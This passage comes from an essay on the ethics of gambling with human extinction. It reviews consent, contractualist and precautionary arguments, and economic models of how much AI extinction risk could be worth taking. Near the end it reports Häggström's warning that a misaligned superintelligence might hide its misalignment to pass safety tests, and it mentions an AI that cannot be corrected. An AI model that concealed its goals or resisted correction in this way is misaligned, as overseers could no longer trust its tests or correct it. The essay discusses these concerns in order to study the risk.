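Hansson points out that requiring everyone's actual consent before exposing them to a risk would give each person a veto. Anyone could stop a neighbour from driving through town or heating a house with coal, and society would come to a standstill. In a catastrophic gamble, vetoes could also conflict. One person might refuse to face the chance of extinction from a technology, while another, dying of a disease it might cure, might refuse to let the project stop. People not yet born cannot consent to either course.

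The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar problem for theories of rights when he asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive, because driving always carries some risk of injuring others. If only probabilities above some threshold count, defenders of rights have to justify the threshold. They have no obvious way to do so, because their tradition treats even stealing a penny as a violation.

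Other philosophers appeal to what people would consent to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing which position they would occupy, or even how likely each position was. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi instead gave them an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would maximise expected utility. Rawls's people would presumably refuse the doubling gamble at any positive d, while Harsanyi's would accept it at any d below 50% if a doubled future had twice the utility. The imagined agreement adds little here, because the answer depends on the decision rule people bring to it.

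Hansson, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Other considerations must sometimes override this right, or social life would be impossible. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because drivers who endanger others accept the same danger from them, and everyone benefits from the roads.

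A project that risks extinction is hard to justify as a fair exchange of risk. Everyone can be allowed to drive, but if ten countries were each allowed to run a project with an independent 5% chance of ending humanity, the combined chance would be about 40%. Only a few could be allowed to run one, and they would owe everyone else something in return, perhaps a share of the profits and a say in the decision. The arrangement must also benefit each exposed person, not just people on average. A contented 20-year-old may lose more from a 5% chance of death than they gain from a new technology, however large the total benefit. The project's backers would also have to compensate people in advance, since nobody could do so after extinction.

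### Judging a risk by each person's prospects

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is right if it can be justified to every individual, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the principle permitting it. People may object only on their own behalf, and their complaints cannot be added together. Saving one person from death therefore takes priority over preventing any number of headaches.

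This is clear enough when the results are certain, but contractualists disagree about risk. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die.

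On an ex post view, we compare the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. Some children will almost certainly die after the second vaccine, and death is a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg, so the first vaccine is better on this view. On an ex ante view, we compare each child's prospects beforehand. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, compared with 8 for the first, so the second is better. Frick defends this choice by imagining that only one child needs the vaccine. Anyone who cared about that child would pick the second, he argues, and the same reasoning applies to each of the million. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but has since changed his position, crediting Frick.

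The ex ante view can approve a gamble with everyone's lives without anyone's consent. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise make every life 50% better. Each person's expected value rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the developers could tell each person that they had acted in that person's interest. If someone stood to gain little, the developers could not say this to them, because they would face the same 10% chance of death.

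The ex ante view can permit even worse gambles when people's interests differ. Suppose the technology would cure one dying patient and do nothing for anyone else. Going ahead exposes each healthy person to a 10% chance of death, while stopping deprives the patient of a 90% chance of life. The patient has the strongest individual complaint, and the view doesn't allow the complaints of the other eight billion people to be added together. Under this view, the technology should therefore go ahead, with an expected death toll of 800 million. A contractualist could reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but to reject the gamble they would have to count it as more than nine times as bad.

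Frick concedes that his view goes too far in a similar case. A mining company can rescue one trapped miner or spend the money making the mine safer, which would cut each future worker's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 future workers, the safety measures would save two lives on average, and Frick would rescue the trapped miner. With 1,000 workers, the measures would save 20 lives on average, and he thinks the company should choose safety. To reach that answer, he adds a separate concern for people's overall well-being. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, objects that the ex ante view seems unnecessary if this concern can give the right answer in such cases.

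The ex ante view's verdict can also depend on whether people know who would die. Rüger imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. The villain will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the others, leaving 25 people slightly disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists spare Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Shooting at that box then gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52, so the ex ante view lets the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference.

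Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount people's complaints by the objective risk they face, not by the chooser's estimate of it. This could protect the hostage, whose position is already fixed, but it is hard to apply to catastrophic gambles. The laws of physics determined whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so the physicists' probability described their own uncertainty. On a strict reading, everyone alive had either a full complaint against the test or none, and the physicists could not be certain which.

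### Separate deaths and simultaneous deaths

If eight billion people are each exposed to a 10% chance of death, each person's fate could be independent of everyone else's, or everyone could live or die together.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 90% |
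| Chance of extinction | practically zero | 10% |

These cases are equivalent on the ex ante view, because every individual has the same prospects in both. The planner in the economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk also treats them alike.

An ex post view can distinguish many separate risks from a single risk of catastrophe, but it may find the separate risks worse. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) discusses a donor, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. If the risks are separate, about 100 people will die without the research and about 50 with it, so Arthur can tell the ten patients that he expects to save more lives elsewhere. If one disaster would kill all 100 million,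 funding the research will almost certainly save nobody. Curran discounts each of the 100 million possible complaints almost to nothing, so the ten patients' claims prevail.

Curran writes about preventing risks. If we applied the same reasoning to imposing them, we would discount everyone's complaint against the shared 10% risk by 90%, while the separate risks would produce 800 million victims with full complaints. That is a respectable reason to think the separate risks are worse, because they make an enormous death toll practically certain. But it doesn't account for what makes extinction different, and it still lets the single dying patient's complaint outweigh everyone else's.

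Francis rejects this kind of discounting. In one of his cases, someone can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. He would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation. On his view, many serious harms can outweigh a few, and even a small risk of death counts as serious, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death. His view handles the dying patient case much better, because eight billion 10% risks of death easily outweigh one person's need for a cure.

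Which case is worse also depends on what happens to the survivors. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, note that the US president and vice president do not travel together. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, a shared flight has a 1% chance of killing both, while separate flights reduce that chance to 0.01%. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the opposite conclusion for a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. Flying together leaves each member's chance of survival unchanged but nearly eliminates the chance that some will be left to mourn the others.

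Extinction would spare everyone from bereavement but leave nobody to continue anything, whereas a society that lost a tenth of its members would suffer terribly but might recover. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths priority over 200 certain deaths. He argues that losing about two thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

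### Equal risks against catastrophe

Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. His proof assumes that people's risks are independent and that a utility function for the number of deaths ranks the options.

Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob, the village's only two doctors. Either Ann dies for certain, or each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Equal risks seem fairer, but they bring a 25% chance that both doctors die. Writing u(n) for the utility of n deaths, someone who prefers equal risks holds that

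¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).

This person must therefore prefer a 50% chance that both doctors die and a 50% chance that neither does to the certain death of exactly one. Keeney calls a utility function with this preference risk-prone. If the preference for equal risks also holds for larger groups, the same person must prefer the shared 10% risk of extinction to the separate risks.

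Keeney's result depends on the assumption that the risks are independent. If a coin toss decides which doctor dies, Ann and Bob face equal risks with no chance that both die. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, say that the independence assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the result to interdependent risks.

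The coin toss still leaves one doctor alive and the other dead. Someone who wants equal outcomes, and not only equal chances, has a reason to prefer that both live or both die. Stefánsson presents both conflicts as trade-offs and does not say how to settle them. Extinction would leave no survivors who fared better than the victims, but this equality would not make any victim better off, so equality of outcomes looks like a weak consideration in that case.

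### People not yet born

Future people complicate these tests because some might live in the aftermath of a catastrophe, while others would never exist if humanity went extinct.

A gamble that ruins the world probably also affects who is born, so a particular person born into that world might never have existed without it. This complicates the complaint that such people seem to have about the gamble, and philosophers call it the non-identity problem. According to Katz, some contractualists reply that they justify principles to types of people, such as children or strangers, so it does not matter which individuals turn out to belong to each type.

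This reply does not help with extinction, which leaves no children or strangers to complain. Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk also needs someone to hold it. Under both theories, it is therefore easier to condemn leaving future people a poisoned planet than leaving no future people at all. Anyone who thinks the loss of future generations is one of the worst things about extinction has to count it as a separate reason against risking extinction, one that doesn't depend on any person's complaint.

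Curran sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people have ordinary claims to our help. She argues that these claims are usually weak, because people today can seldom do much to change any one future person's chances. Her argument is less reassuring for someone imposing a risk, because a project with a 10% chance of poisoning the planet could greatly worsen the prospects of everyone born afterwards.

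### What precaution requires

When nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, many people appeal to precaution. In law, the precautionary principle mainly concerns evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it means that authorities may, and often should, act against a danger to health or the environment that scientists reasonably suspect but cannot yet prove. The principle appears in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 and in European Union law.

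Philosophers have proposed stricter rules, such as maximin, which requires choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It rules out the doubling gamble at any positive d, if refusing is safe. It also rules out crossing a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. In Baum's AI example, refusing could also end in extinction, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

A milder version uses a range of probabilities and selects the option whose lowest possible expected utility is highest. If d lies between 10% and 60%, and a doubled future has twice the utility, the doubling gamble could be worth as little as 0.8V, so the rule excludes it. If d is at most 40%, the lowest figure is 1.2V and the rule selects the gamble. Stefánsson mentions a less cautious variant that averages each option's highest and lowest expected utilities, weighted by the chooser's optimism. With equal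 weights, it selects the gamble even when d ranges from 10% to 60%, because the average of 1.8V and 0.8V is 1.3V.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin but, building on Rawls, limits it to cases that meet several conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- The chooser cares relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
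- The other options could have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.
- The threats in question are realistic, and not just imaginable.

These conditions permit crossing the road, because people have a fair idea of how dangerous it is. The risk of extinction from AI may meet the first condition, since Stefánsson describes experts' probabilities for it as guesses. The second is harder to meet, because people who are dying or very poor may care a great deal about what a new technology could bring. And if refusing the technology is also dangerous, no option guarantees anything worth having.

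Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm is less rigid than maximin. Under it, regulators should take special measures against a risk with a catastrophic worst case, even if they cannot reliably judge its probability. They should also consider what those measures cost and whether the measures create serious risks of their own. The principle leaves open how much extra protection against catastrophe is justified.

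Sunstein included costs because he thinks stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. For example, they would forbid both spraying particles into the stratosphere and leaving the planet to warm, because either might cause a catastrophe.

The objection doesn't apply to maximin, because maximin compares options and always permits at least one. It doesn't apply to the legal principle either, because that principle permits precautions without banning everything that might be dangerous. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that people must also apply the principle to the precaution itself. If a possible catastrophe is enough to rule out the particles, it also rules out any alternative that is just as threatening. Steel adds that people should choose the least costly way to achieve a given level of protection.

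These replies show that a precautionary principle need not contradict itself, but they do not settle how much protection to seek. When both acting and refusing to act could lead to extinction, people still have to compare how likely each is to cause it. Postponing the decision can help if better evidence is coming, but delay also has disadvantages.

### How much effort a possible catastrophe can demand

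Finding better evidence takes time and money, and it is hard to say when to stop. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that existential risks make this especially hard. Drug regulators can stop collecting evidence at some point because patients need a decision. But if the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, hardly any other need seems important enough to justify stopping, so the risk could absorb every available resource, like a black hole.

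Munthe compares this reasoning with Pascal's wager, which recommends religious devotion because even a small chance of escaping eternal torment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the wager gives no clear guidance, since many religions make conflicting demands, and that there is better evidence for existential risks. Munthe answers that preventing the catastrophes we can imagine would also require conflicting actions. He adds that a minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary unless people already knew how much effort a poorly understood threat deserves.

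If the loss is finite, ordinary decision theory limits how much it is worth giving up to learn whether a technology is safe. Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of raising the future's value, V, by 5% and a 1% chance of destroying the future. Using it now has an expected value of 0.99 × 1.05V, or 1.0395V. A perfect study would let humanity use the technology only if it was safe, which raises the expected value to 1.0495V. The study is therefore worth at most 0.01V, or 1% of the future's value. But if the future could contain trillions of people, someone who values it accordingly might still judge the study to be worth more than everything that people now own.

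One of the two ways out Munthe suggests is to look for an option that is good enough, such as studying a new agricultural technology for a reasonable period and then deciding. Spending less would be irresponsible, and spending much more would be hard to justify. The standard for "good enough" has to be absolute, because an existential risk would pull any compromise among the available options towards spending everything. Munthe admits that nobody has worked out what that standard should be.

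His second suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to set limits on an investigation before it begins. He thinks people are reluctant to start large projects without a clear end, and reluctant to abandon them once started. Without limits, they may ignore existential risks altogether or spend too much on lesser ones. The stopping point can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as it allows a serious investigation. For a catastrophic gamble, this means deciding in advance what to investigate and for how long. Reaching the time limit does not by itself justify going ahead with the gamble, because the investigation may have found no good reason to think it safe.

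## Economic models of how much extinction risk AI could be worth

Deciding in advance how long to study a risky technology does not settle how safe it must be. For advanced AI, a few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the highest acceptable risk of extinction from standard assumptions about wealth, health and the value of life. Their answers range from less than one in 10,000 to more than 90%. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much rich people gain by becoming richer and whether a successful AI would also make people live much longer.

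### How much more wealth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone alive now and in the future, giving later years less weight. AI could make consumption, meaning what people buy and use, grow much faster. It could also kill everyone. The planner measures how good a year of life is with the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average and death has a utility of 0. The parameter γ is the curvature, which sets how fast extra money loses its value. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more dollar by two if γ is 1, by four if γ is 2 and by eight if γ is 3. When γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which has no upper limit. When γ is greater than 1, utility can approach ū but never exceed it.

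Jones chooses ū to fit the value Americans place on their lives. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. At a curvature of 2, this gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's average. Utility is 6 today and 6.9 at ten times today's consumption, and it approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. No amount of money can therefore make a year of life more than a sixth better. At a curvature of 3, the limit is a twelfth.

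### Deriving the cutoff

Suppose the planner must either deploy the AI permanently or never deploy it, and that deployment has a probability d of killing everyone at once. The planner is indifferent when

U(without AI) = (1 − d) × U(with AI),

so the cutoff is 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

Each U is a sum over all future years. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, which combines a 1% death rate with 1% for impatience, after allowing for births. At that rate, a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50. With a curvature of 2, utility each year is 7 − 1/c, and the constant 7 is worth 7 × 50, or 350. The 1/c term shrinks as people get richer. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, so the 1/c term is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, and U is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, so the 1/c term is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, and U is 341.7. The cutoff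 is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Even immediate infinite consumption adds little at the higher curvatures. At a curvature of 2, it removes the subtracted part, which raises U from 341.7 to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%. Growth of 10% a year already provides two thirds of the possible gain. At a curvature of exactly 1, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a curvature above 1.

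Longer lives make far more difference than faster growth. If AI halves the death rate to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. Dividing the constant 7 by the discount rate then gives 467 instead of 350, and the cutoff at a curvature of 2 rises to 29%. Almost all of that comes from the longer lives, since halving the death rate with no extra growth would already give a cutoff of about 26%. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In this model, each addition to consumption is worth less than the last, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year lived at the same standard.

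Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers the total discount rate to 0.55%. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 0.05% and the cutoff rises to 91%. I would not put much weight on the 91% figure, because at a discount rate of 0.05%, about 60% of the future's value lies more than 1,000 years away. The result therefore depends on the lower death rate and the resulting faster population growth lasting for millennia.

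### Made-up risks and the option of waiting

Jones also has a simpler model in which the planner chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner should eventually switch the AI off. The time to do so is when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk.

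With logarithmic utility, people reach that point only when they are 55 times as rich as today. This takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, they reach it after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is five. A year of life is already worth more than that, at six years of consumption, so the planner should never switch the AI on with either curvature.

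Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Both are well within the range of expert opinion, and the choice between them determines whether a planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 40 years or not at all. The cutoffs in the table don't depend on an invented risk, but using them still requires an estimate of the actual risk.

A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreements between people. At a curvature of 2, a person with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, so they would run the AI even at a risk of 2% a year. Jones observes that poorer people would generally be more willing to take the gamble than richer ones.

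A cutoff calculated by comparing deploying AI now with never deploying it can also mislead people who can wait. Suppose the risk is 4% today and would fall to 2% after ten years of safety work. With 10% growth and a curvature of 2, never deploying AI is worth 325 and deploying it now is worth 328, so the 4% risk is below the cutoff. But waiting ten years and then deploying it is worth about 331. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and only then apply calculations like his.

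*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work by assuming that the economy still grows by 2% a year when the AI is off. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% annual extinction risk, this shortens the optimal running time from 37 years to 15, because switching the AI off no longer means giving up all growth. The effect is smaller when AI would make the economy grow much faster than 10%.

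Houlden then considers a six-month pause before deploying an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% annual risk. If the pause cuts the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, it can raise the value of the future by as much as 3.27%. But in most of his cases it lowers the value slightly, because people have to wait for the benefits. He also calculates the best length for a pause if the annual risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. A five-year pause would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would cut it to about 0.27%.

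In August 2025, Houlden announced an error in the code for these longer pauses. The program sometimes chose an option that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases, so his original conclusion, that it is worthwhile only under fairly narrow conditions, was too strong. He had already warned readers not to take the numbers too literally.

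Houlden also mentions an objection to the upper limit on utility. An infinitely rich person today can live better than one could 1,000 years ago, because medicines and other products are better. If inventions raise the limit, AI could raise it too. In Jones's model, raising the limit from 7 to 8 only for the future with AI would lift the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to about 19%. The low cutoffs at higher curvatures therefore depend on the assumption that AI would give people more of what money can already buy, but little that is new.

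### What a planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner find much lower cutoffs in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, revised from 2025 work). They consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the most important decisions. In their main example, the AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and utility has a curvature of 1.5. The planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. The cutoff is 45% with logarithmic utility and about one in 87,000 with a curvature of 2.

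That last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9% for the same curvature, even though AI brings faster growth in Growiec and Prettner's model. The main reason is that the models differ on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner set it at minimum subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing. Under the same assumptions, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If people today consumed only 100 times the minimum, the cutoff would be about 6% instead of 0.28%. Jones's approach is more believable here because he fits his model to what people will pay to avoid danger.

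Growiec and Prettner also consider later disasters, which could happen if, for instance, an AI that begins with good goals can't be corrected when circumstances change. In their main example, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI took over, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that makes up only 0.28% of the future's value, the same percentage as the cutoff. Anyone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive now should reject both the 0.28% cutoff and the 196-year figure.

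Growiec and Prettner next ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make the AI completely safe. They use logarithmic utility, which makes the planner relatively willing to gamble. To avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. With safe AI, utility averages about 20.8 a year after discounting, so a 10% chance of losing everything lowers expected utility by a tenth of that, or 2.08. Since utility is the logarithm of consumption, losing 2.08 every year is equivalent to consuming only e^(−2.08), or 12.5%, of what people otherwise would.

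The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption is growing by 30% a year. A society that gave up 87.5% would always be about seven years behind one that gave up nothing, though it would start at an eighth of today's living standard. Much smaller risks also justify large sacrifices. If there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if that doesn't happen, a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption a year.

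Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They calculate how much complete safety would be worth, without showing that money can buy it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, accounts for how well the spending works. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For a risk spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the spending works well enough. In most of the cases he considers, at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

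### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in an operation but will die soon without one. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could bring that improvement. He therefore thinks some critics are wrong to compare AI development to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can refuse to play.

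His first model counts only the years of life that people now alive can expect. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − d) × 1,400 > 40,

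so the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good, it rises to 67%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. If people discount the future at 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The cutoff then falls to 44%. The 97% figure also depends on medicine making little progress without superintelligence. If other research would raise the average remaining life to 400 years, the cutoff without discounting would be 71%.

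### When waiting makes AI safer

A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. People also die while they wait, at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, compared with a rate m₁ of 0.07% after a successful launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

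At that point, the improvement in safety from waiting a little longer equals the chance of dying before the launch. If the risk is already below this level, launching immediately is optimal in the model.

Suppose the starting risk is 50%. If safety research reduces it by 5% a year, the best launch date in the model is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is about four years and the risk at launch is 3%. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, at 50%, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small reduction in risk. The wait is longest when research is fast enough to justify a delay but too slow to remove most of the risk quickly.

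Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and risk aversion. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, his formulas give these results:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9 years | 32% |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| Same, and life after launch twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
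| Same, with moderate risk aversion | 9 years | 31% |

Discounting favours a longer wait because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life. If life would be better after the launch, a shorter wait is favoured, since people miss more by waiting. Risk aversion makes the planner only slightly more careful. Bostrom bases his measure of risk aversion on health economists' studies of how people value longer lives. Someone with this level of risk aversion would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice as many remaining years, but would accept the gamble if the chance of death was below 40%. Health economists normally study ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether the same measure holds for lives of more than 1,000 years.

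### A short pause before deployment

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AI developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can only study weaker systems before then. Once that system exists, researchers can examine it, run it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and hardly any progress after that.

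Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for a few months or years after the system exists but before deploying it widely. In many cases, it is also better to reach that stage sooner, so that the period of rapid safety progress begins earlier. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The recommendation is only as reliable as the assumed timetable, which he bases on plausible reasoning rather than measurements. If having the real system helped safety researchers less than he expects, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

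Bostrom also models safety tests. At the start, the planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk, for example, fails 30% of the time. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. The planner's estimate then falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

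The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, might hide its misalignment. He was responding to a podcast remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but the warning applies equally to Bostrom's tests. If the most dangerous systems were the best at passing, a series of passes would be much weaker evidence of safety, and could even be evidence of danger.

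A pause could also go wrong. Bostrom suggests that developers might move their work to secret projects or less careful countries, that computing power might build up and make later progress more sudden, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer use its head start to pause, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. He admits that the leaders' head starts may be only a few months, too short for many of the pauses in his models.

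### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's models count only people who are alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, although he has argued since 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Even modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. In the example where the starting risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching after nine years gives people an average of 774 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

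Counting only expected years of life also ignores who dies. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His first model therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction as equal to certain death for 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest, though the second would horrify most people.

Bostrom has replied to critics that the model is meant to show only that any risk below 97% would increase life expectancy under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected results are the same. He also writes in his paper that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

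Häggström objects to such disclaimers, calling the decision to set future generations aside a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed without taking responsibility for it. That seems too harsh as a criticism of the method, because philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept. It is fairer as a criticism of the presentation, because Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without limiting that claim to the case where only people now alive matter.

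Häggström also objects that most people care about more than how long and how well they live. They may care about humanity's future, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, though this leaves out anyone not yet born. He expects that concern to have little effect overall, since the young care about their parents and grandparents just as the old care about their children and grandchildren.

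The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, and if it fails, the patient's family survives. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on everyone at once, including healthy children. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he does not insist on everyone's. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

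Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so in his models they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, he argues, the best launch date overall moves earlier. That argument assumes the worst off would share in the benefits, which would depend on who controlled the AI.

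Growiec and Prettner doubt that anything like a benevolent planner will make the decision. They expect it to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to risk extinction and may feel that competition forces them to go ahead. In their main example, lowering the curvature of the planner's utility function from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 0.28% to 45%.

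## Safety calculations made before nuclear tests and particle colliders

A risk cutoff is useful only to someone who can estimate the risk. No established theory gives the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so economists have to assume a figure. Physicists have sometimes been able to use known physics instead, as they did before testing nuclear weapons and switching on large particle colliders, to work out whether the experiment could destroy the world. The feared disasters did not happen, but that is little evidence that the risk was acceptable, because an experiment with one chance in 1,000 of ending the world would also nearly always end harmlessly.

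### Could a bomb ignite the air?

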